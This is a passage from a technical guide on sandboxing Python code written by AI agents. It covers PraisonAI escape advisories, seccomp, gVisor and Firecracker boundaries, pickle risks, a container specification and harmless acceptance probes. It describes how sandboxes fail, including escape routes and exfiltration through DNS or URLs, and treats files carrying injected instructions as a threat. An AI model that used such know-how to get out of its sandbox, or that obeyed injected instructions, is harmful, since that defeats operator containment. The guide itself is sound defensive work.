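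`__self__` still passed the check seven weeks later, so the maintainers can't have applied the underscore rule to dot notation. Applying it in both modes would have stopped the `__self__` attack at its first step. It would probably have stopped CVE-2026-40158 as well, because the special method that takes a name as text has a dunder name itself. It wouldn't have helped against format strings. The rule would also reject any class that calls `super().__init__()` to set up its parent, but that matters little for short programs written by a model. PraisonAI already applied the rule in its guarded `getattr`, but it checked dot notation against a list of names.

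This exercise works on any project with a few published flaws. The reader takes the fix for one flaw and checks which of the flaws in later advisories it would have prevented. If fixes would usually have prevented none of them, the maintainers are blocking individual escape routes.

A broad repair can usually be stated without mentioning the attack. Examples are "Untrusted code can't change the builtins" and the smolagents rule that no operation may return a module the developer hasn't authorized. A narrow repair such as "Block `dict.pop`" makes sense only to someone who knows about the September 2010 attack. A broad rule also has to be enforced at a point that every route passes through. The format-string flaw showed that PraisonAI's list wasn't.

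Narrow repairs can disable more ordinary Python than broader ones, even when they look like less work. pysandbox's narrow repair stopped users from deleting items from their own dictionaries, and it still missed `dict.__init__`. A read-only mapping for `__builtins__` would have let users keep deleting those items. If a project's release notes list more and more harmless features that no longer work, the maintainers may lack a good place to enforce the rule they want.

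### Learn from other projects' flaws

Most of the PraisonAI flaws had precedents elsewhere:

- pysandbox had hidden `__self__` by 2011 and blocked the main frame attributes in 2013. RestrictedPython had to close its own route through frames in 2023.
- JFrog had used attribute names passed as text against smolagents in September 2025.
- Jinja had dealt with format strings in 2016.

None of this required original research from PraisonAI's developers, only a search through the histories of similar projects.

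Anyone building a restricted environment can do that search before release. Stinner twice recommended pysandbox's test suite to people with new sandboxes, and the escape routes it covers are still a useful checklist, although it was written for much older versions of Python. For each published flaw, the developer can write down the assumption that failed and turn it into a harmless test, such as reading the name of a class or the label of a frame. An environment isn't ready if it fails several of these tests. If it passes, it has at least avoided the published mistakes.

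The five PraisonAI flaws have at least fourteen identifiers between them, so it helps to match up the identifiers before counting. Otherwise, some flaws will be counted two or three times. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-61774* (2026), for example, links PYSEC-2026-3533 to CVE-2026-57120. Some of the advisories give version numbers for `praisonai` and others for `praisonaiagents`, so a search for one name may miss a flaw filed under the other. Databases also publish at different times. The CVE record for the `__self__` flaw came out on 21 July, nearly eight weeks after Positive Technologies published its entry.

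### What published flaws leave out

Advisories record failures that somebody found and published. Nobody counts the restricted environments that held or the ones that failed unnoticed, so readers cannot tell from these histories what share of restricted environments fail or how long one typically lasts. Advisories are also more likely for open projects, where researchers can read the source and get credit for finding a flaw. A company's internal formula evaluator may run for ten years without an advisory, whatever its quality.

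The number of flaws found in a period depends heavily on who was looking for them. Stinner's account mentions no new escape from pysandbox for more than two years before the 2013 challenge, and then two in less than a day, though the sandbox hadn't become worse. Similarly, five PraisonAI flaws may have been found in eleven weeks partly because one report drew other researchers to the same file. The count doesn't show that PraisonAI was weaker than a rival with no advisories.

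The content of the fixes is better evidence than their number. If fix after fix adds one more name to the same blocklist, that is a good reason not to rely on the list against hostile code, even if nobody can predict when the next bypass will come. A record with no known bypasses is harder to interpret. Before giving it any weight, a buyer should ask who has tried to break the environment, for how long, and whether they could see the source code. If the vendor can't name anyone who has tried, the record is weak evidence of security.

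## Choose, limit and test an outer boundary

Untrusted code can obtain `open` in many ways, but to open a file, start a program or contact another machine, the process must make a system call to the operating system's kernel. An outer boundary acts at the system call or beneath it, so one limit covers Python's `open`, SQLite's own file routines and a C function called through `ctypes`.

Several arrangements that developers use for isolation don't limit that step at all.

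### Subprocesses, virtual environments and subinterpreters

A subprocess keeps the host's objects out of reach and protects the host from crashes. By default, though, it runs under the host's account and inherits the host's environment variables, so it can read the same files, use the same API keys and contact the same machines.

A virtual environment isolates code even less. It is a directory with its own set of installed packages, and it changes where Python looks for modules. Code running in one can open any file it could open outside it.

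In *Extending subinterpreters with sandboxing capabilities*, a thread on Python's discussion forum, a developer who had failed to confine untrusted code in other ways proposed giving each subinterpreter its own restrictions. One contributor replied that every subinterpreter contains the full CPython runtime, so it is as hard to sandbox as the main interpreter. Another posted a short loop that builds longer and longer lists, to show that a subinterpreter that exhausts the memory takes down the whole process. A third gave the usual advice, which is to run "the Python process in a sandbox" rather than run a sandbox in Python.

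### A process with a system-call filter

The lightest real boundary is a subprocess that gives up most of its system calls. Linux provides a feature for this called seccomp. *Running Untrusted Python Code*, a programmer's description of a small web service, uses it as follows:

1. The service starts a new Python process, which has ordinary permissions.
2. That process sets limits on its own resources and loads a seccomp filter. It can't undo either.
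3. It passes the untrusted source to `exec`.

The filter lets the process write to standard output and standard error, which are already open, and makes forbidden calls fail with the error "operation not permitted". It can't allow access to one file and refuse another, because a seccomp filter can check the numbers passed to a system call but can't read the path they point to. Landlock, a newer Linux feature, can restrict access by directory. Importing a library opens files, so with a seccomp filter this strict, the host has to import numpy before it loads the filter.

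A filter doesn't stop code from using up the machine's resources, so the service caps processor time, memory and file size with `setrlimit`. The parent process also stops the child after two seconds, because a sleeping program uses no processor time and would never reach that cap. The cap on file size doesn't apply to a pipe, so a host that collects output through one should also stop reading after a fixed number of bytes.

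This filtering adds little overhead. *SysComb* (2026), a study of ways to intercept system calls, timed one of the simplest calls at 166 nanoseconds without interception and between 2,658 and 12,019 nanoseconds when a separate monitoring program handled each call. An ordinary seccomp filter runs inside the kernel, so calls don't have to pass through a separate program. *Sandlock* (2026), which describes a tool of this kind for AI agents, argues that containers and virtual machines bring too much machinery for a Python call that lasts 50 milliseconds. The tool's target startup time is under 10 milliseconds.

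The programmer behind the web service would normally use a virtual machine and calls the process sandbox "less secure and more fun". Untrusted code in the sandbox still makes system calls directly to the host's kernel, so a bug in any permitted call could let the code escape.

### Containers, gVisor and small virtual machines

A container gives a group of processes its own view of files, network and other processes, and limits the group's memory and processor time. According to *Abstraction of Trusted Execution Environments as the Missing Layer* (2025), a survey of isolation technologies, the Linux kernel provides this separation, and every container shares that kernel with the host.

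gVisor, which Google developed, puts a second kernel in between. *Isolation Failure From Shared Storage* (2026) explains that it intercepts most system calls and carries them out in an ordinary process called the Sentry, written largely in the memory-safe language Go. Another process handles files. Untrusted code that triggers a bug in the handling of a system call therefore usually triggers it in the Sentry, and still has to get from there to the host.

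A virtual machine runs its own complete kernel, and the processor's virtualization features isolate its memory from the host's. Firecracker, which many agent sandboxes use, emulates only a few devices to keep the boundary small.

Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026), in *AI Code Sandboxes*, compared five products on one Linux server, using the settings each comes with. They ran 28 probes that looked for details of the host, such as its processor model or disk serial numbers, and checked whether the process that does the isolating had a system-call filter of its own:

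| Product | Kind of boundary | Probes that revealed the host | Filter on the isolating process |
|---|---|---|---|
| E2B | Virtual machine (Firecracker) | 0 | Permits 55 system calls |
| microsandbox | Virtual machine (libkrun) | 0 | None |
| arrakis | Virtual machine (Cloud Hypervisor) | 1 | On 32 of 33 threads |
| gVisor | Second kernel | 2 | Permits 84 system calls |
| Daytona | Docker container | 10 | None |

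The probes show how much of the host each boundary hides, which is not quite the same as how hard it is to escape. The last column is more useful to a buyer because it shows how much two products of the same kind can differ. Docker's default filter blocks 44 system calls, but Daytona starts its containers in privileged mode, which turns the filter off. An operator would have to change Daytona's source code to turn it back on.

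The main argument against relying on a plain container is that it shares the host's kernel. Over two years, Andronchik and Lokhmakov counted 11 published flaws in the five isolation engines and about 3,500 in Linux. Most of the Linux flaws would not help an escape, but containers expose more of the Linux code than the alternatives do. They assume a single organization running untrusted code on its own machines. A service with competing customers faces further risks, such as timing leaks. *Isolation Failure From Shared Storage* notes that gVisor sandboxes started from the same image may still share underlying files.

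gVisor has been a common choice for model-written code for some time. In 2021, when OpenAI was testing Codex, an early code-writing model, it had to run thousands of generated programs against unit tests. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, describe a sandbox with gVisor as its main protection for the host. Firewall rules blocked every connection that the experiment didn't need.

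### What the isolation costs

gVisor makes some operations slower. In one healthcare deployment of AI agents, *Caging the Agents* (2026) reports 2 to 5 milliseconds more for each new network connection and 20 to 40% more time for reading files in sequence. That hardly affected the agents, which spent half a second to three seconds waiting for each answer from the model. Memory-heavy code may suffer more, because gVisor translates memory addresses twice. *Sandlock* also warns of trouble with build tools that depend on fine details of system calls.

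*Tracekit Box* (2026), which gives every agent job its own virtual machine, reports that Firecracker boots in the low hundreds of milliseconds. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (2026), which describes the sandboxes DeepSeek uses to train agents, reports that Firecracker machines use more memory than containers and start more slowly. But when *Locked In, Leaked Out* (2025) added up to seven memory-intensive workloads on the same host, performance fell in ordinary containers and stayed level in Firecracker.

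Setting up packages often takes longer than setting up the boundary. In *Readie*, Sivaraman, Li and colleagues (2026) started a gVisor container that needed pandas, PyTorch and NLTK, on a machine with nothing stored beforehand. The container took 17.4 seconds to become ready, including 15.0 seconds to download and unpack the packages. When the packages were already on disk in compiled form, importing one of the three took between 1.0 and 2.8 seconds. Restoring a snapshot, a saved copy of a sandbox's memory with the package loaded, took at most 0.42 seconds.

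Their own system, Readie, chooses such snapshots automatically. In their measurements, it cut start-up time on three agent benchmarks to about a ninth, but total running time fell only from 4.4 hours to 3.35, because the code itself took most of the time. A team can get much of the benefit by installing its packages in advance and keeping the image on the machine. A team that uses snapshots should take them before any task's data or credentials enter the sandbox, because every copy starts with the memory saved in the snapshot.

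Remote execution services run the code on a provider's machines, so an escape lands there instead of beside the developer's application. The software company LogRocket timed five of them in 2026, from the request until a command had actually run:

| Service | Time to create a sandbox |
|---|---|
| E2B | 0.72 seconds |
| Daytona | 0.74 seconds |
| Vercel | 1.85 seconds |
| Modal | 2.44 seconds |
| Blaxel | 2.82 seconds |

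Hugging Face's reference page lists Blaxel's startup time as under 25 milliseconds. This is the time to wake a hibernating machine, so the two figures don't conflict.

Price is a smaller obstacle. ComputeSDK's *Sandbox Benchmarks* (2026) includes a set of developer tasks that takes about a minute and a half, and puts the price of one run at 1.8 cents on E2B, 2.5 on Modal and 3.3 on Vercel. ComputeSDK calls its results independently verified but also sells services to the providers it ranks, so LogRocket's timings are probably the safer guide to speed. A bigger drawback of a remote service may be that the data leaves the organization.

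### Interpreters that hold no host objects

A developer can also avoid CPython by using a separately built interpreter, which can run Python-like code without the object graph that leads from a string to every loaded class. A contributor to the forum thread said that the Python language could be sandboxed, but that CPython can't be sandboxed from within.

Monty is Pydantic's interpreter for a subset of Python, written in Rust to run code that language models produce. Starlark is a small language with Python's syntax that Google created for its build tool Bazel. Programs in either can open files or network connections only through functions that the host supplies. Standard Starlark also forbids recursion and `while` loops, so every program ends, although it can take a very long time.

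These interpreters start almost instantly and suit formulas, rules and short scripts that call a few tools. They can't load numpy, and they usually run inside the host's process, where a memory bug in the interpreter would expose the host. Each function the host supplies to them needs as much care as any other tool.

PyPy's sandbox runs as a separate process and turns each attempt to use the operating system into a message to a controlling program, which decides how to answer. *Running Untrusted Python Code* calls it promising for anyone who can't use virtual machines. But the sandbox has had little maintenance for years, so a team that adopted it would probably have to maintain it.

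Another option is CPython compiled to WebAssembly. A core developer in the thread recommended the version for WASI, a standard interface that lets a program access only the directories its host grants. The host running the WebAssembly program needs limits too, as the Pyodide escapes showed.

### Which boundary to choose

| Option | What enforces the limit | What the code still shares with the host | Main cost | What would have to fail |
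|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process with seccomp and resource limits | The host's kernel | The kernel, and any files the filter lets it open | Writing a filter that the libraries can live with | A permitted system call, or the filter |
| Container | The host's kernel | The kernel | Building and storing an image | The kernel, the container software or a setting |
| gVisor | A second kernel, with a filter around it | A small part of the host's kernel, and mounted files | Slower files and system calls | The second kernel, then usually something outside it |
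| Small virtual machine | The processor and a virtual machine monitor | Emulated devices | Memory and boot time | The monitor or the host's virtualization code |
| Remote service | The provider's boundary | Only what the developer sends and accepts back | Delay, fees and sending data away | The provider's boundary, or the handling of results |
| Small interpreter | The interpreter | Its process, and the supplied functions | Few libraries | The interpreter, or a function that does too much |

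For an agent that reads hostile text or serves the public, gVisor or a small virtual machine is a sensible default. A virtual machine is better when customers who don't trust one another share hardware. A remote service suits a team that doesn't want to run either of these and is allowed to send the data out. The filtered process is good enough for brief calculations on a machine with nothing valuable on it, and also works well inside one of the stronger boundaries.

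Outer boundaries fail too, often through misconfiguration. A second layer helps if the same mistake can't defeat both. For example, a seccomp filter and a container both depend on the host's kernel, whereas a virtual machine around the container adds a different kind of barrier. A static check can add a little more protection inside the boundary.

The host can limit how long a compromise lasts by creating a sandbox for each task and deleting it afterward. A program that takes over the sandbox then can't wait there for the next user's data or leave behind an altered library. However, deleting the sandbox doesn't recover anything the program has already sent elsewhere.

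### What isolated code can still use

Untrusted code doesn't need to escape a sandbox if the host has already given it access to what the sandbox should protect. The sandbox should get a copy of only the files its task requires, and the copy should be read-only unless the task is to change it. Mounting a home directory for convenience exposes everything in it. Mounting Docker's control socket is worse, because code that can reach the socket can start new containers and give them any access. *Sandlock* aims to let a host preview a program's file changes before deciding whether to keep them, which would suit agents that edit documents.

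Credentials are harder to keep out of the sandbox, because an agent may need them to do its job. A proxy outside the sandbox can hold the key and add it to approved requests, so the code can use the service but can't copy the key. Where that isn't practical, the token should cover one narrow task and expire soon. For build systems, Tokarev and Pearl similarly recommend disposable containers, no network and short-lived tokens.

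If the code needs the network, the usual control is a list of permitted domains, according to *Tracekit Box*. A proxy or firewall outside the sandbox should enforce the list, because in CVE-2026-2654 a check inside the interpreter left internal addresses reachable. Code can still send data out if any permitted site accepts uploads, and it can hide data in the URL of an ordinary request. DNS lookups can also carry data, so the host has to control them.

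Tools let untrusted code send requests across the boundary to the host. If the host offers a function that sends e-mail, the code can send e-mail without breaking through the boundary. The function should run on the host, treat every argument as hostile and do one small job, like the exchange-rate function that accepts only a currency code. Firecracker makes this easier because the host can open specific channels to the virtual machine without giving it a network connection.

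### Why a pickled result undoes the isolation

Finally, the sandbox has to return an answer, and the host has to read it. Python programmers often use `pickle` for this, since it handles almost any object. But loading a pickle can run code, and here the sandbox would supply that code:

```python
import pickle

class Result:
    def __reduce__(self):          # how to rebuild this object
        return (len, ("abc",))

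data = pickle.dumps(Result())      # in the sandbox
pickle.loads(data)                 # on the host: 3
```

The host expected a `Result` but got the number 3 because `loads` called `len`, the function named in the pickle. The sandboxed code specified the function, but the function ran in the host's process, with the host's permissions, before the host could inspect what it received. A stronger sandbox would not prevent this, because the code can trigger the call without escaping.

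This is why smolagents' remote executors default to JSON, which can represent text, numbers, lists and similar values but not an instruction to call a function. If a developer sets `allow_pickle=True`, smolagents still tries JSON first but falls back to pickle with a warning, so code in the sandbox can trigger the fallback by returning an object that can't be converted to JSON. Hugging Face says to use the option only with a fully trusted execution environment, which rules it out for hostile code.

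`numpy.load` refuses pickled objects unless the caller sets its own `allow_pickle` option, and a host should leave that off.

A result returned as JSON is still untrusted input. It can be enormous, or it can contain text that a web page would run as a script, or instructions aimed at the model that reads it next. A host should also avoid opening a returned image or spreadsheet with a complicated library in its own process, because a malformed file might exploit a bug in that library. No sandbox can prevent the code from returning false numbers.

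### A specification for one agent

Suppose a company offers an agent that answers questions about a customer's data file. The model writes short programs that use numpy and need no network access. The customer may have received the file from someone else, and it could contain instructions for the model, so the company should assume that some of the programs will be hostile.

Rabin, Hostetler and colleagues (2025), in *SandboxEval*, describe a useful model for the set-up. Dyff, an open-source platform for assessing AI systems, runs untrusted code in gVisor under an ordinary user account, with time and resource limits. It blocks all network traffic except to a few addresses that its own infrastructure needs, and it provides data as a read-only copy. The specification below follows the same pattern. Its numbers are starting points that the company should adjust after measuring some normal tasks:

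| Item | Value | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary | gVisor, on a machine that holds no other secrets | An escape should find little |
| Lifetime | One program, then delete the sandbox | Nothing carries over to the next task |
| Software | A fixed image with Python and numpy, already on the machine | Quick start, and no downloads |
| Input | A read-only copy of one file | The program can't alter the original or read other files |
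| Writable space | 64 MB in `/tmp`, plus Docker's small shared-memory area | Enough for temporary arrays |
| Account | An ordinary user with no special privileges | The program can't change the system |
| Network | None | The task doesn't need it |
| Credentials | None | The task doesn't need them |
| Tools | None | The program only calculates |
| Processor and memory | One core and 1 GB | One task can't slow the others |
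| Processes and threads | 256 | Stops runaway copying |
| Time | 30 seconds, enforced from outside | Works during long calls in C |
| Result | At most 64 KB of JSON, with up to 50 named numbers | Easy to check |
| Errors | The first 4 KB, as plain text | Lets the model correct its mistakes |

If the company needed to run files from rival customers on one machine, it should replace gVisor with a virtual machine for each task.

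With Docker and gVisor installed, this command applies most of the table:

```
docker run --rm -i --name job-4182 \
  --runtime=runsc --network=none --log-driver=none \
  --read-only --tmpfs /tmp:size=64m,noexec \
  --mount type=bind,src=/jobs/4182/data.csv,dst=/input/data.csv,readonly \
  --user 65534:65534 --cap-drop=ALL --security-opt no-new-privileges \
  --cpus=1 --memory=1g --memory-swap=1g --pids-limit=256 \
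  --env OPENBLAS_NUM_THREADS=1 \
  numpy-job:7 python -I -
```

`runsc` is gVisor's program for running containers. The host sends the model's code through standard input, which is what the final dash is for, and reads the answer from standard output. Some of the settings are easy to get wrong:

- Docker normally saves a container's output in a log file on the host, with no size limit. `--log-driver=none` prevents an endless `print` loop from filling the host's disk.
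- The limit on processes also counts gVisor's own threads. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found 30 of these in their test, so a limit that suits an ordinary container may be too low.
- Killing the `docker run` command can leave the container running. When the 30 seconds are up, the host should run `docker kill job-4182`.

An account that can run Docker commands effectively has administrator rights on the machine. The company should therefore run this command from a small service that accepts only a program and a file, and should not give its public web application access to Docker.

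The host reads the result with a function that accepts nothing except short names and ordinary numbers:

```python
def read_result(stream):
    raw = stream.read(65_537)
    if len(raw) > 65_536:
        raise ValueError("too much output")
    result = json.loads(raw, parse_int=float)
    if type(result) is not dict or len(result) > 50:
        raise ValueError("wrong shape")
    for name, value in result.items():
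        if len(name) > 40 or type(value) is not float or not math.isfinite(value):
            raise ValueError("unexpected value")
    return result
```

The function stops reading one byte past the limit, so it never loads a huge answer into memory. It checks that numbers are finite because Python's JSON reader accepts infinity and "not a number". If the function raises any exception, the host should treat the run as failed. The names are still text that the program chose, so a web page has to display them as plain text, and the model shouldn't have access to other powerful tools when it reads them.

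### What SandboxEval found

A typing error in one option can make a sandbox behave differently from its specification. SandboxEval is a set of 51 Python tests that check a sandbox from the inside. Nineteen look for information about the system, its directories and its files, 17 try to manipulate files or their permissions, eight try to communicate with the outside, and seven attempt dangerous operations such as shutting the machine down.

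Rabin and colleagues wrote the tests by hand. They had first asked three versions of Code Llama to write them. Only 16% of the output was valid Python, or 40% after they removed the surrounding explanations, and most of the valid programs still didn't run properly. They also designed the tests to avoid real damage. For instance, to find out whether code could delete a file, they checked the file's permissions instead of deleting it.

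They ran the suite on a working installation of Dyff, which blocked every attempt at external communication and every dangerous operation, and let the code write only beneath `/proc` and `/tmp`. But the tests found environment variables containing keys, internet addresses and hashes, so the team reviewed whether the container needed them. On an ordinary research laptop, every attempt at external communication succeeded, and so did the attempts to restart or shut down the machine.

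The best argument for such tests is that they discovered the environment variables even though Dyff's developers had designed the platform for untrusted code and published its configuration. The blocked operations are slightly weaker evidence, because SandboxEval records "Denied" both when a test meets a permission error and when it merely fails to return the expected result. A test with a missing library could therefore look like a successful defence. The laptop runs help rule this out for the communication tests, because the same code worked there with nothing blocking it.

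### An acceptance list

The company can test its own specification in the same way. Each probe below is a short program that does no harm, and the tester submits it through the same entry point as the model's code:

| Probe | Expected outcome |
|---|---|
| Calculate the mean of a column in a test file | The right answer |
| List the names of the environment variables | Only the names that the image and the command set |
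| Print the user number with `os.getuid()` | 65534 |
| Print the kernel's release with `os.uname()` | A gVisor release, not the host's |
| Open the data file for appending, then close it | An error |
| Create an empty file in `/`, then one in `/tmp` | An error, then success |
| Look for a marker file that the tester has placed elsewhere on the host | Not found |
| Connect to a test server inside the company, one outside it, and the cloud provider's metadata address | All fail, and neither server records a connection |
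| Look up a domain name | An error |
| Write 100 MB to `/tmp` | An error at about 64 MB |
| Build a 2 GB string with `b"x" * 2**31` | The sandbox runs out of memory, and the host keeps working |
| Start 300 threads that sleep for a few seconds | An error before the last one |
| Run `sum(range(10**10))` | The host stops it after 30 seconds, and no container remains |
| Print 1 MB of text | The host rejects the result |
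| Return the pickled number 3 | The host rejects it without unpickling |
| Create a marker in `/tmp`, then look for it in a second run | Not found |

The first probe confirms that ordinary programs still work. The tester should also run the list of probes once in a plain container on a spare machine, with the network on and the limits off. The forbidden operations should succeed there, because if one fails in both places, the test doesn't show that the boundary blocked it.

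If a probe gives the wrong result, the team should correct the setting and rerun every probe on the list, because fixing one setting can loosen another. The probes should also run automatically before each release and after any upgrade of Docker, gVisor or the image.

None of the probes attacks gVisor itself, so the company depends on gVisor's developers to find and fix flaws there, and on its own staff to install the fixes. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found that the developers of isolation software usually publish a fix on the day they announce a flaw. Products built on that software can take much longer to adopt the fix. E2B's self-hosting package still defaulted to a Firecracker version that nobody had updated for 399 days. The specification's owner should therefore record the boundary's version in it and subscribe to the project's security announcements.
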